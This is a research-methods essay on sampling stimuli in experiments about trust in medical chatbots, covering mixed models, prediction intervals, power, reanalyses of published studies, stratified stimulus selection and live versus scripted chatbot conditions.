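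This supports the claim that warmth raises trust on average across medical scenarios like these ten, but it does not show that warmth will raise trust in a new scenario. To predict the effect there, the researchers need a prediction interval, the range in which the effect for a new stimulus is expected to fall. It combines the variation between scenarios with the uncertainty about the average, so it extends 2.26 × √(0.25² + 0.11²) to each side and runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. If a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions about chest pain, warmth would probably raise trust but could lower it. If the estimates are exactly right and the effects follow a bell curve, warmth would lower trust in about 12% of scenarios.

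Adding scenarios affects the two intervals differently. Throughout the table, the average effect is 0.30, τ is 0.25 and each condition has 500 people.

| Scenarios | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.40 to 1.00 | −1.0 to 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.08 to 0.68 | −0.5 to 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.55 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.12 to 0.48 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

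With thirty scenarios, the average effect is fairly well established, but the prediction interval still includes negative effects. Adding more scenarios would not change that, because the true effect differs between scenarios.

Crossing the stimuli with condition is only a partial solution, though it is sometimes mistaken for a complete one. Chang and Lane trace one version of this mistake to a misreading of a 1999 article, whose first author later wrote that such designs deal with poorly matched materials but not with generality. In another of their made-up examples, people rate the same three flavours as ice cream and as cake. Ice cream scores 6.3 points higher than cake for one flavour and 3.0 higher for another, but 1.3 lower for the third. The overall preference for ice cream is highly significant in the usual test (p = 0.001) but not significant in the mixed model (p = 0.18).

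Researchers can also sample one kind of stimulus well and another badly. Using ten scenarios doesn't show how other warm chatbots would do, and the prediction interval applies only to new scenarios with the same two chatbots. To generalize to both new chatbots and new scenarios, researchers would need several of each and a model with random effects for both chatbots and scenarios.

### What a mixed model cannot fix

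If an experiment used only one chatbot per condition, a mixed model cannot separate the effect of warmth from the effects of each chatbot's other characteristics. Westfall and colleagues therefore considered their model suitable only for studies with more stimuli than stimulus categories.

The researchers could still calculate how much chatbots would have to vary to undermine the result. If σ² is 1.44 and each condition has 500 people, a difference of 0.30 stops being significant once σ_S exceeds about 0.09 points. If σ_S is 0.3, the confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1. To judge whether chatbots vary that much, the researchers would need an estimate of σ_S from other studies, such as persuasion experiments that tested many models.

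With three to five stimuli, software will report an estimate of τ, but the estimate will be imprecise. Suppose it is 0.25. Even if the researchers had measured the effect in each scenario perfectly, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 1.6 with three scenarios, from 0.15 to 0.72 with five, and from 0.20 to 0.34 with thirty.

The estimate of τ can also be zero. With three scenarios and 500 people per condition, this would happen about one time in five even if the true τ were 0.25, because the three effects would differ no more than chance differences between people could explain. If the researchers then drop τ from the model, they are running the usual test, whose confidence interval is too narrow. An estimate of zero from three scenarios is therefore weak evidence that the scenario doesn't matter.

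Researchers can also leave τ out by mistake. In lme4, a common R package for fitting mixed models, the term `(1 | scenario)` lets scenarios differ only in average trust, while `(condition | scenario)` also lets the effect of warmth differ between them. Researchers who use the first term can truthfully report a mixed model with random effects for scenarios, but their analysis assumes that warmth has the same effect in every scenario. In the example with ten scenarios, the standard error would drop from 0.11 back to about 0.076. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) used simulations to argue that researchers who test hypotheses should include all the random effects their design calls for. Judd and colleagues broadly agree, but would drop some of the more complicated terms if the software can't fit the full model.

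### Why more participants may not be enough

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect. When participants are the only sample, adding enough of them can bring power arbitrarily close to 100%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that when everyone responds to the same sample of stimuli, adding participants typically raises power only towards a maximum below 100%, which depends on the stimuli and may be low.

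The number of chatbots also limits power in the nested chatbot experiment. With an unlimited number of participants, the researchers would know exactly how much people trust each chatbot they tested, but they would still be comparing the average of ten warm chatbots with the average of ten neutral ones, a sample size of twenty. If warmth truly adds 0.30 points and σ_S is 0.3, power cannot exceed 56%. The ceiling is 29% with five chatbots per condition and 97% with thirty.

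With 1,000 people and ten chatbots per condition, power is about 45%. Recruiting 9,000 more people raises it to 55%. Keeping the 1,000 people but using thirty chatbots per condition raises it to 78%, even though each chatbot then talks to only about 17 people.

Judd and colleagues make the same calculation for experiments in which everyone judges the same faces, half from each of two categories. For a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), if differences between faces account for 30% of the variation in ratings, the maximum power is only about 20% with eight faces and about 70% with 32. They say many researchers assume that enough participants will guarantee adequate power, and they cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

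Researchers can also raise power by making the stimuli more alike, for instance by editing facial hair out of photographs. Judd and colleagues point out that the conclusion then applies only to similarly uniform stimuli. If ten warm chatbots all use the same template with different names, σ_S will be small and the result may well be significant, but it will apply only to that template.

Another way to sample more stimuli is to give different participants different ones. Judd and colleagues imagine 30 participants who each respond 15 times. The experiment would sample 15 stimuli if everyone got the same set, and 450 if each person got a separate set. If 450 stimuli are too many to find, dividing the participants into three groups of ten, each with its own set, would still raise the number to 45. Each participant responds 15 times in all three designs.

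### Reanalyses of published data

All the chatbot figures above depend on invented values of σ_S and τ. In real data, the variation between stimuli might be too small to matter, and several teams have reanalysed existing results to check.

In a 2012 article, Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed that ignoring either the participants or the stimuli substantially biases an analysis. They used hypothetical data and three well-known data sets from social psychology. One came from Daryl Bem's experiments on whether people can sense future events, another from a video game in which participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot black and white men who might be armed, and the third from a study by Blair, Chapleau and Judd.

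Wolsiefer and colleagues estimated the bias for three tests of implicit attitudes, in which researchers infer people's attitudes from their quick reactions to words and faces. Each data set contained responses from about 3,200 people on a public website. Ignoring the variation between stimuli inflated the test statistics by about 60%. With that much inflation, a result that the usual analysis puts 3.2 standard errors from zero would be only about 2 standard errors away, on the edge of significance.

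The largest changes came from brain imaging. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed scans of 111 people who had looked at ten angry faces, ten fearful faces and three simple shapes, concentrating on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. In the usual analysis, the difference between its responses to faces and shapes was 26 times the uncertainty of the estimate. Treating the faces and shapes as samples reduced this ratio to 2.8. For angry versus fearful faces, the ratio fell from 3.3 to 0.7, a difference that chance could easily produce.

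The usual analysis found that 59 of 100 brain regions responded differently to faces and shapes, and the new one found 2. For angry versus fearful faces, the count fell from 27 to none. One region that dropped out was the fusiform face area, which had shown the strongest response to faces in the usual analysis. Its response varies so much from face to face that twenty faces were too few to establish an average.

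These figures may somewhat overstate the role of the faces. Westfall and colleagues note that many of their data sets came from studies that showed everyone the stimuli in the same order, so some of the apparent variation between stimuli could be an effect of the order. In simulated data with no variation between stimuli, the method gave nearly the same results as the usual analysis, except that with only 16 stimuli the effects were about 18% weaker relative to their uncertainty. When the simulated stimuli did vary, the usual analysis produced false positives up to 65% of the time at the 5% threshold, with no more than 64 participants.

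Westfall and colleagues examined 100 brain-imaging experiments from 94 randomly selected papers. In 63 of them, the researchers used several stimuli and clearly needed to generalize beyond them, so the published statistics are probably inflated. Some of the other 37 were excluded from that count only because they used a single stimulus per condition, which made it impossible to treat stimuli as random effects.

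The number of stimuli mattered greatly in two tasks given to the same group of people. In one, nearly everyone heard the same six stories, and treating the stories as a sample weakened the average result by 45%. In the other, a computer chose each person's arithmetic problems from more than 7,000, and treating the problems as a sample weakened the results by only 4%.

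## Which chatbots and scenarios to sample, and how many

A computer drew those arithmetic problems at random from a known list, but researchers who study trust in chatbots have no such list. They write a warm system prompt and a neutral one, think of a few medical complaints and perhaps ask a colleague whether the complaints seem realistic. If they then fit a mixed model, they treat their choices as a random sample from an undefined population.

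### Whether hand-picked stimuli count as a sample

Tal Yarkoni (2022) extended Clark's criticism to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis*. One of his examples is a replication of "verbal overshadowing", the finding that describing a robber's face makes people worse at picking him out of a line-up. Many laboratories tested more than 2,000 participants in total, all with the same video. Yarkoni refitted the data with an extra term for variation between videos. The size of that variation can't be estimated from a single video, so he tried several values, and the interval for the average effect widened until it included zero.

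Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips replied in *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability* (2022) that stimuli often differ systematically rather than at random. If a researcher thinks of ten complaints and all ten are mild, a random effect for complaints will measure how much mild complaints differ from one another but provide no information about emergencies.

Psychologists once had a large literature on the "risky shift", the idea that people take bigger risks in groups than alone. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, this literature relied almost entirely on one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. A mixed model fitted to stimuli from that set could not have revealed the problem. The article recommends that replications use new stimuli, or the original ones plus new ones, just as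 they use new participants.

Yarkoni's article already contains an answer to Bear and Phillips. He argues, as he did in an earlier article with Westfall and Nichols, that hand-picked stimuli can still count as random. Researchers who leave out the random effect but still make a general claim also rely on an assumption, that other stimuli don't vary, and it is a worse one. Yarkoni also suggests that researchers make narrower claims and design experiments with more variation, and he doesn't present random effects as a cure.

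This seems right, but it means that the interval from a mixed model shows only the minimum uncertainty, because it accounts only for the kind of variation in the sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which is mainly about language models as substitutes for participants, helps clarify what the interval covers by describing a hypothetical researcher who repeatedly draws new scenarios, some more likely to come up than others. On that reading, results from hand-picked complaints apply to the complaints that this research team would tend to think of, which may be very different from the ones people bring to a chatbot.

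### Different populations, different averages

Even with unlimited money, researchers would have to decide which chatbots they want to generalize to. Suppose there are ten chatbots on the market. A sympathetic manner raises trust by 0.10 points for the most popular one, which handles 70% of conversations, and by 0.30 for the second most popular, which handles 20%. It raises trust by 0.60 for each of the other eight, which together handle the remaining 10%.

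A system prompt can also make a chatbot gush. Suppose that gushing lowers trust in the most popular assistant by 0.40 points. And suppose that by next year this assistant is so sympathetic by default that asking for more sympathy changes nothing. The "average effect of warmth" could then be any of these:

| Population | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All ten assistants, counted equally | 0.52 |
| The same assistants, weighted by use | 0.19 |
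| Gentle and gushing personas on the most popular assistant, counted equally | −0.15 |
| Next year's assistants, weighted by use | 0.12 |

Which of these averages is correct depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how warmth affects the public should weight each chatbot by how much people use it. A company choosing a persona for its own assistant needs the result for that assistant, not an average over all ten.

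Weighting models by use requires usage data, which companies may not publish. Weighting them equally requires deciding what counts as a separate model, since companies release several sizes and versions. Personas have no natural weights, because nobody can say how common gushing personas are among all possible system prompts. No sampling method can include next year's models. Researchers can test several generations of a model to see whether the effect is changing, but extending that trend to future models is a forecast.

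Ben-Michael and Branson (2026) formalize this point for experiments that use texts, images or videos in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*. They define the effect of an attribute such as profanity only relative to a "target distribution", which specifies how much weight each kind of text gets. Averaging over texts that contain the attribute can give a different answer from averaging over all texts. For example, chatbots are probably warmest with people who are upset, so an average over naturally warm replies would mostly describe how upset people react to warmth.

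### Choosing stimuli to rule out confounds

In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn and his co-authors avoid much of this difficulty by choosing stimuli to test the reason for an effect rather than to represent a population. Simonsohn says earlier advice called for dozens or even hundreds of stimuli but gave little guidance on how to choose them. He thinks five to ten can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them well.

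Psychologists typically choose stimuli unsystematically and keep no record of how they did it. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis propose a procedure called Mix-and-Match, which is a form of stratified sampling. Researchers divide the possible stimuli into groups, or strata, and draw some from each according to rules that others could repeat. For the headache experiment, stratified sampling could work like this:

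1. Define what qualifies, for example any complaint that an adult might describe to a chatbot in a few sentences.
2. List the differences that could offer another explanation for the result. Sympathy may seem out of place in an emergency, and people may react differently when they ask about a child.
3. Form strata from these differences, such as urgent and non-urgent complaints, each about oneself or a child.
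4. Collect candidates for each stratum from a source that the researchers don't control, such as the index of a medical handbook.
5. Draw the same number from each stratum with a random number generator, and publish the code.
6. Write a warm and a neutral reply to each complaint, with the same advice in both.

The three researchers also provide a form on which others can disclose how they chose their stimuli. A reader could then see, for example, that a team had thrown out four complaints and why.

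Stratifying prevents drawing ten mild complaints in a row. But it deals only with differences that someone thought of in step 2, and step 6 does not rule out the confounds that come with any edit.

### Reading a stimulus plot

Simonsohn and his coauthors also want researchers to look at the result for each stimulus. The published article on the experiment about revealing secrets gave only the averages over all 20 pairs of stories, 2.55 and 3.20. Simonsohn's stimulus plot has one panel with the two averages for every pair and another with the difference between them, along with the spread of differences expected from chance alone if every pair had the same true effect.

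That second ingredient is necessary because measured effects vary by chance even when the true effect is the same in every scenario. If five people each toss a fair coin 20 times, the lowest number of heads will average between seven and eight, and the highest between twelve and thirteen. In the headache experiment with ten scenarios and 1,000 people, suppose warmth adds exactly 0.30 points in every scenario. The smallest of the ten measured effects would still be about −0.07 on average, and the largest about 0.67. A researcher who found a slightly negative effect in one scenario would therefore have no reason to look for an explanation.

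For the same reason, the number of significant stimuli is a poor measure of how much the stimuli differ. Comparing that number with the number expected by chance if all the stimuli had the same effect is more informative. If all 20 pairs of stories had the same true effect and each had a 55% chance of reaching significance, we would expect 11 significant pairs, which is the number in the reanalysis.

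Sometimes an average near zero hides large effects in both directions. Simonsohn reanalysed an experiment in which 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. The published conclusion was that poses did not influence participants' willingness to interact with Black partners, whom they chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But they chose one of these men 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and 13% when it was expansive. Ignoring direction, the pose changed how often participants chose each Black partner by an average of 12.7 percentage points. If about half the participants saw each pose, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 6.5 points, so some of this variation is probably real. Simonsohn asked for the photographs but did not get them, so the cause is unknown.

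A mixed model would have revealed this only if someone had looked at the separate estimates, which researchers seldom report. Simonsohn also objects that mixed models assume the effects are symmetric around their average, when one odd stimulus might account for most of the result.

### Where the two approaches disagree

In many experiments the two approaches give much the same advice, which is to use more stimuli and report where they came from. They differ when real products combine the attribute being studied with something else. Suppose warm assistants on the market also write longer replies. A representative sample would keep that difference in length, while a researcher who wanted to rule out confounds would remove it. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of product wants the difference kept, since its patients will get the warmth and the length together, but a psychologist who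 wants to know whether warmth itself creates trust needs it removed.

Ben-Michael and Branson let researchers choose a point between these extremes. Their method starts with a large pool of texts from a language model or a database, and describes each text with a list of numbers that captures features such as its topic. It then sets the probability of showing each text so as to minimize

(1 − α)B² + αG² + λK.

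B is the largest bias that could result from other differences between texts with and without the attribute. G is the largest bias that could result from differences between the texts with the attribute and the target population. K measures how far the new probabilities depart from the texts' natural ones, and λ sets how much that matters. α sets the balance between B and G, from counting only confounds at 0 to counting only representativeness at 1. For warm and neutral replies, a low α would mean showing the longest warm replies less often and the longest neutral ones more often, until the two sets were similar.

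The method works only with existing texts, so if the neutral chatbot never writes long replies, the researchers have to leave long warm replies out of the comparison and accept a narrower conclusion. It also depends on which features the researchers measure. If people react to an unmeasured feature, such as an insincere tone, the researchers will mistake its effect for an effect of the attribute.

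The approaches also differ in how they spread participants over stimuli. Researchers who want a precise average should use many scenarios with a few people in each, while those who want to know the effect in each scenario need many people per scenario. With the spread of trust ratings assumed in the earlier calculations, it takes about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 in a single scenario. A thousand people are therefore enough for two scenarios, but if they are divided over ten, the chance of detecting the effect in any given scenario falls to about 24%.

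The advice to use five to ten stimuli works best when effects are large or when each person responds to many stimuli. It is less convincing for a claim about the average effect, because the confidence interval in the headache example included zero with five scenarios and a τ of 0.25. Five stimuli can also miss a problem. If warmth backfires in one complaint out of five, a random sample of five complaints will contain no such case about 33% of the time, compared with 11% for a sample of ten. Stratifying by type of complaint helps if the researchers have guessed which type might make warmth backfire.

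Neither approach protects against a confound that all the stimuli share. If every warm reply is longer than its neutral counterpart, the stimulus plot may show similar effects across ten scenarios even if length rather than warmth caused them.

### Ways to get many stimuli

Researchers can take stimuli from a published set. This saves work and prevents them from choosing stimuli that suit their hypothesis, but their results then depend on how the original set was selected, as in the risky-shift research. If the set is large enough, software can pick matched pairs from it. The R code in *Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020) draws 50 pairs of male and female faces from a database, with the two faces in each pair close in age and width. Anyone can check the selection by running the same code. To match chatbot replies this way, someone would first have to measure comparable features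 of each reply, such as its length, reading level and accuracy.

Matching can itself lead to wrong conclusions, as *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom* (Strand, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, 2018) shows for research on spoken words. Researchers in that field commonly divide words into "low" and "high" groups on some continuous property, select subsets that match on other properties, and compare the subsets. The longer article on the same work, *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, treats the choice of items as one of the many flexible decisions that can produce false positives. There may be thousands of acceptable subsets, and a researcher who tries several will eventually find one that gives a significant result. Fixing the matching rules and the random seed before collecting data removes that opportunity.

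Stratified lists take more work because someone has to define the strata and fill each one. They are most useful for scenarios, where doctors or users can name the important differences in advance.

A language model can write a hundred warm replies in minutes. Psychologists already use AI for similar purposes, and APS's *New Content From Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* describes AI-generated materials for inducing emotions as high in quality and cheap to produce at scale. Most of the work is therefore in checking that the replies are warm and the advice is correct.

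The replies may also be too alike. Suppose the effect of warmth has a standard deviation of 0.25 points across all possible warm replies, but only 0.07 across replies by the same writer. From thirty replies by one language model, researchers would conclude that wording hardly matters, but their average would typically miss the average over all writers by about 0.24 points, almost as much as if they had used a single reply. Eight replies from each of four writers would reduce the error to 0.12. Using several models and a few human writers is therefore better than asking one model for more variants.

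Researchers can build system prompts by combining randomly chosen components. With five greetings, four ways of expressing sympathy, three levels of formality and five closing lines, there are 300 possible prompts. Each participant can get a different one, and researchers can estimate the effect of each component. Some combinations will be incoherent, such as a jokey greeting followed by solemn condolences, so researchers need a rule for excluding them. All 300 prompts also reflect the same people's idea of warmth.

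The same principle can extend to the whole procedure. In *Meta-studies for robust tests of theory*, Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment on subliminal priming, in which people respond to cues they are not aware of seeing. They varied 16 features at random, which gave nearly 5,000 small experiments with 346 people at six sites. A trust experiment could vary the chatbot's name, the screen layout and the wording of the trust question in the same way. This takes more programming, and each version gets so few responses that researchers can interpret only the overall pattern.

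A study can include many chatbots and scenarios without showing all of them to every participant. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022) cites simulations in which detecting smaller effects may take more than 100 stimuli, too many for one person to judge carefully. Its own simulations suggest that standard methods still give reliable estimates and adequate power when each person rates only a subset, even if a substantial share of the ratings is missing by design. However, researchers learn less about each participant and need software that can handle the missing ratings.

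*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) used such a design. For each session, an app drew 20 portraits from a pool of 210. Ten were photographs of real people, five came from ChatGPT and five from Google's Imagen 3. Each identity had a real version and one from each generator, and nobody saw the same identity twice in the main test. The design sampled portraits well but included only two image generators.

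### A design for the headache experiment

Suppose the researchers have £10,000 to find out whether warmth raises trust in medical chatbots. Each participant has one conversation and costs £4. A persona pair (a warm system prompt and a neutral one that is otherwise as similar as possible) costs £100 to write and test. A scenario also costs £100, including a doctor's list of what correct advice must contain. Each language model costs £200 to set up.

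Suppose also that the effect of warmth varies with a standard deviation of 0.20 between persona pairs and 0.25 between scenarios, and that particular combinations add no further variation. The researchers treat the models as fixed, so their conclusion will cover only the models they name. Each row of the table uses the whole budget, and the standard error accounts for variation among persona pairs, scenarios and participants.

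| Persona pairs | Scenarios | Models | People | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,400 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 1,900 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 24 | 4 | 1,200 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 40 | 4 | 300 | 0.15 |

The first design has the most participants and the largest standard error, though an analysis that ignored variation among the stimuli would put that error at 0.05. The third design is close to the best possible for these costs and has about an 85% chance of detecting a true warmth effect of 0.30 points. The second is not much worse, so it is a reasonable option for researchers who can't find 24 good scenarios. If persona pairs and scenarios varied half as much, the best design would have about 13 pairs, 16 scenarios and nearly 1,600 people. A small pilot or published results from similar experiments would help researchers choose these values.

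For the third design, the researchers could divide the scenarios into six strata: mild, unclear and urgent complaints, each about oneself or someone else, with four scenarios in each stratum. The 20 persona pairs could cover five ways of being warm, such as sympathy, praise and humour, with two people and two language models each writing one pair for each way. In half of the pairs, the neutral persona would give extra factual detail so that its replies were as long as the warm ones. If warmth raised trust only in the pairs without this extra detail, length would be the likely explanation, although the design could detect only a large difference between the halves. The four models might be those behind two popular assistants, the previous version of one of them, and a model that anyone can download.

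There are 3,840 combinations of condition, persona pair, scenario and model, so most will have no participant. This doesn't matter as long as the computer keeps the assignment balanced, with 50 people for each scenario, 60 for each persona pair and 300 for each model, and each of these groups split evenly between the conditions. With 300 people per model, the experiment can show whether warmth has roughly similar effects on all four models, but it would probably miss a difference of less than about 0.4 points between the effects on any two.

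Before collecting data, the researchers should preregister the design by publishing a dated plan that they can't change unnoticed. The plan should name the target population and include the rules for drawing stimuli, the random seed and the full list of prompts and scenarios. It should give the exact mixed model, including the terms that let the effect of warmth vary between persona pairs and between scenarios. It should also include rules for weighting the chatbot models, since equal weights and weights based on use may give different averages, and for handling replies that turn out to contain wrong advice. Without such rules, the researchers could drop an inconvenient scenario after seeing its result and call it confounded. Simonsohn suggests that a stimulus plot may lead researchers to drop a suspicious stimulus from their next study, which is safer than dropping it from the current one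 after seeing the results.

The published article should include a stimulus plot for the scenarios and another for the persona pairs. With only 25 people per condition in each scenario, the measured effects would range from about −0.4 to 1.0 even if the true effect were 0.30 everywhere, so only extreme outliers would deserve attention. The estimates for the six strata, with 200 people each, are more precise. Reviewers may still ask why warmth had so little effect in the case of back pain, and the researchers may not know. *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, a journal exchange about replication, asks editors to expect and tolerate such unexplained differences. Otherwise researchers have a reason to go back to using a single stimulus, which can't reveal differences between stimuli.

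A leave-one-out check repeats the analysis without each stimulus in turn. Suppose ten scenarios have an average effect of 0.30 because nine have an effect of 0.20 and the tenth has one of 1.20. Without the tenth, the average drops by a third. With 24 scenarios, one scenario seldom has that much influence, so it is more useful to leave out a whole stratum, all the personas by one writer, or one of the four models.

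The article should also state how far its conclusion extends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to specify the people, tasks, setting and AI system for which they expect a result to hold, and what further evidence they would need to extend it. It advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general. The researchers in this example could write that warm system prompts raised reported trust by an average of 0.30 points among British adults who asked one of four named models about everyday medical complaints in a single conversation. They could add that they expect similar results for other complaints in the same six strata, but don't know whether the effect would hold for other models or after weeks of use.

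## Scripted chatbots and live models

The £10,000 design for the headache experiment relies on live conversations, so the researchers cannot know in advance what any participant will read. They could instead have used scripted conditions, with every reply written before the participant arrives.

### From fixed text to a product on the market

Researchers have more than these two options. The table runs from the least freedom for participants to the most.

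| What participants meet | What researchers hold constant | What participants can change |
|---|---|---|
| A description of an AI system | The whole text | Nothing, and they have to imagine the system |
| A screenshot, transcript or video | Everything the AI and its user say | Nothing |
| A branching script | All possible replies and the rules for choosing among them | Which of the prepared replies they see |
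| A hidden human operator | The operator's instructions and tools | The course of the conversation, within those limits |
| A live model with a system prompt | The model, its settings and the prompt | The content, tone and length of the conversation |
| A deployed product | The choice of product and the task | Anything an ordinary user can change |

Scharowski and colleagues used videos, and Denecke and Gabarron used transcripts. With a branching script, participants click on options or type words that a program recognizes, and the researchers can still list every possible conversation.

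No such list is possible when a person secretly plays the part of the machine, a setup researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) had five operators speak through a robot head with 25 people about ethical dilemmas. With the most restrictive controls, operators read an automatic transcript of the user's speech and mostly pressed buttons for prepared lines. With the freest, they wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke in their own voices. Users preferred the robot in the headset version, and the restrictive controls produced the longest silences. Reporting only that a human operator played the robot therefore describes a condition incompletely. Operators also differ from one another, so an experiment with one operator has the same problem as an experiment with one warm chatbot.

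A language model can now do the operator's job. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes free software that places a live chatbot inside an online questionnaire and records the conversation. The simplest alternative is to send participants to a public chatbot and have them return afterwards. This gives researchers little control, and the company may add instructions that outsiders can't see. But if the study is about that public chatbot, researchers don't have to show that an experimental one resembles it.

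### What a live condition estimates

A script delivers one text to everyone in its condition. A live condition delivers a distribution of conversations. If C is a whole conversation, each participant gets one draw from

P(C | model, system prompt, participant),

where "participant" includes everything the person types. Even if the same person could start again with the same words, chance would produce a somewhat different conversation.

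Random assignment in such an experiment determines only the prompt. The effect is therefore

E(Y | warm prompt) − E(Y | neutral prompt),

where Y is the trust rating and E is the average over participants and over the conversations that the prompt leads to. This is the effect of assignment to a prompt, which may differ from the effect of warmth.

Suppose 90% of conversations under the warm prompt are warm, as are 30% of those under the neutral prompt, because the model is friendly by default. If a warm conversation raises trust by 0.50 points and the prompts make no other difference, the measured effect will be (0.90 − 0.30) × 0.50, or 0.30 points. With a less friendly model, whose neutral conversations are warm only 10% of the time, the same prompts would produce an effect of 0.40 points, even though people respond to warmth in the same way.

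Comparing the conversations that turned out warm with those that did not can give a biased estimate of how warmth affects trust. Polite or upset participants may draw warmer replies from the model, and random assignment does not balance such differences between warm and cold conversations. Dividing the effect of assignment by the difference in the share of warm conversations, here 0.30 by 0.60, recovers the 0.50-point effect of warmth only if the prompt changes trust through warmth alone.

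System prompts meant to vary one feature of a chatbot rarely vary only that feature. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had people in Germany ask a live chatbot about brain-computer interfaces. Some met "Kai", which had a human avatar, and others met "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip. Silva Luna and colleagues published both system prompts. Kai's included instructions to give a friendly greeting, use casual language and short acknowledgements such as "good question", explain technical terms with everyday examples, and end each reply with a follow-up question. InfoBot's required formal, precise language without the word "I", and did not require examples or questions. If people had trusted Kai more, they might have been responding to its clearer explanations.

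The experiment still gives a company choosing between Kai and InfoBot the comparison it needs. Because the prompts are published, other researchers can also repeat the experiment without the follow-up questions.

### A thousand conversations with one chatbot

Live models solve one part of the sampling problem. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 write a new message for each participant, even in the condition where everyone was supposed to get the same generic arguments. The results therefore did not depend on the wording of one message the researchers happened to pick. Argyle and colleagues compare the model to a very well-trained confederate, someone who plays a role in an experiment for the researchers.

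A thousand chats with one model and one prompt are still many texts from one system, just as a well-trained confederate is still one person. Suppose trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 among people who read identical replies, and differences between conversations add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total standard deviation is √(1.44 + 0.25), or 1.3. With 500 people in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions rises only from 0.076 to 0.082. The ordinary analysis already includes this variation because each person had a different conversation.

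It does not include the variation between chatbots, which raised the standard error to 0.43 in the earlier calculation with one chatbot per condition. With live conversations, that figure still rounds to 0.43. If the model behind the warm prompt tends to overpraise, it may do so in all 500 conversations, and adding more would only give a more precise estimate of how participants react to overpraise.

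Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages were no more persuasive when a language model tailored them to the reader. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics who warned against treating this finding as conclusive, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

### When replies depart from the plan

A model may not follow its system prompt throughout. For example, a chatbot prompted to be warm can turn businesslike when someone asks for a list of symptoms. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social and computer scientists, advises researchers to check the conversation logs against criteria set in advance and to report deviations. The people who read the transcripts should not know which prompt produced them. If they read 100 randomly chosen transcripts and find no lapses, the true lapse rate could still be as high as about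 3%.

A manipulation check measures how warm the chatbot seemed to participants, whereas an audit examines what the model wrote. The model may have written sympathetic sentences in every conversation that hardly any participants noticed. Participants may also find the neutral chatbot warm because it helped them.

Researchers can use software to audit more text than people could read. Argyle and colleagues converted everything GPT-4 wrote for each participant into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the results in two dimensions. Texts from the same condition clustered together, so the texts did differ between conditions. They then had another model summarize each main argument in one sentence and plotted the summaries. These overlapped across conditions, which suggests that the conditions differed in format but not in their central argument. One-sentence summaries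 leave out most of the supporting facts, though, so the check could have missed a difference in how much evidence people received.

Chatbots with different personas often differ in other ways too, as they did in readability in the Harborview experiment. Researchers can measure length, reading level and the number of factual claims from the transcripts. But adjusting for these statistically can mislead in live chats, because participants also influence them. Someone who already trusts the chatbot may ask more questions and so receive more text. A better approach is to use the prompts to equalize reply length, as the £10,000 design would for half of its persona pairs.

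Longer replies can also slow a conversation. The software by Bermudez Schettino and colleagues displays one character every 20 milliseconds unless researchers change the setting. At that pace, the 21-word difference in the Harborview experiment would add about two and a half seconds. The wait before a reply also varies. In tests of two models, with text shown as it was generated, the typical delay ranged from about half a second to two seconds, but in the worst condition one reply in twenty took more than 20 seconds to start. The delay depended most on the model and the company hosting it. An experiment that compares two models may therefore also compare a fast chatbot with a slow one, unless the researchers record the delays and hold back the faster replies.

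Excluding participants because the chatbot refused to answer them can bias the comparison between conditions. Suppose the warm chatbot declines to discuss chest pain and tells people to call a doctor, while the neutral one answers. Excluding the refusals would remove many participants with alarming questions from the warm group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Researchers should look for refusals in a pilot and revise the prompt. In the experiment, they should count refusals in each condition and keep those participants in the main analysis.

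The same applies to people who hardly use the chatbot. Silva Luna and colleagues excluded 180 of the 1,048 people who completed their live experiment for sending no message or giving the same answer throughout several blocks of questions. In an earlier experiment without a live chatbot, they excluded 47 of 909. The remaining groups did not differ significantly in size, which is reassuring, but the result describes people who chose to talk to the chatbot. Someone put off by Kai's avatar may have left without sending a message.

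### Chance, updates and retired models

A single reply can give a misleading impression of a model. For *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) collected ten answers from GPT-4 to the same riddle about which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight replies began by naming Keira, whom the riddle describes as the oldest child in her family. Two of these eight went on to say that Clarissa had an elder brother, and another concluded that none of the three had one. The other two replies named Clarissa from the start. A researcher who saved just one answer for a trust experiment could have made the chatbot look competent or confused, depending on which answer it was.

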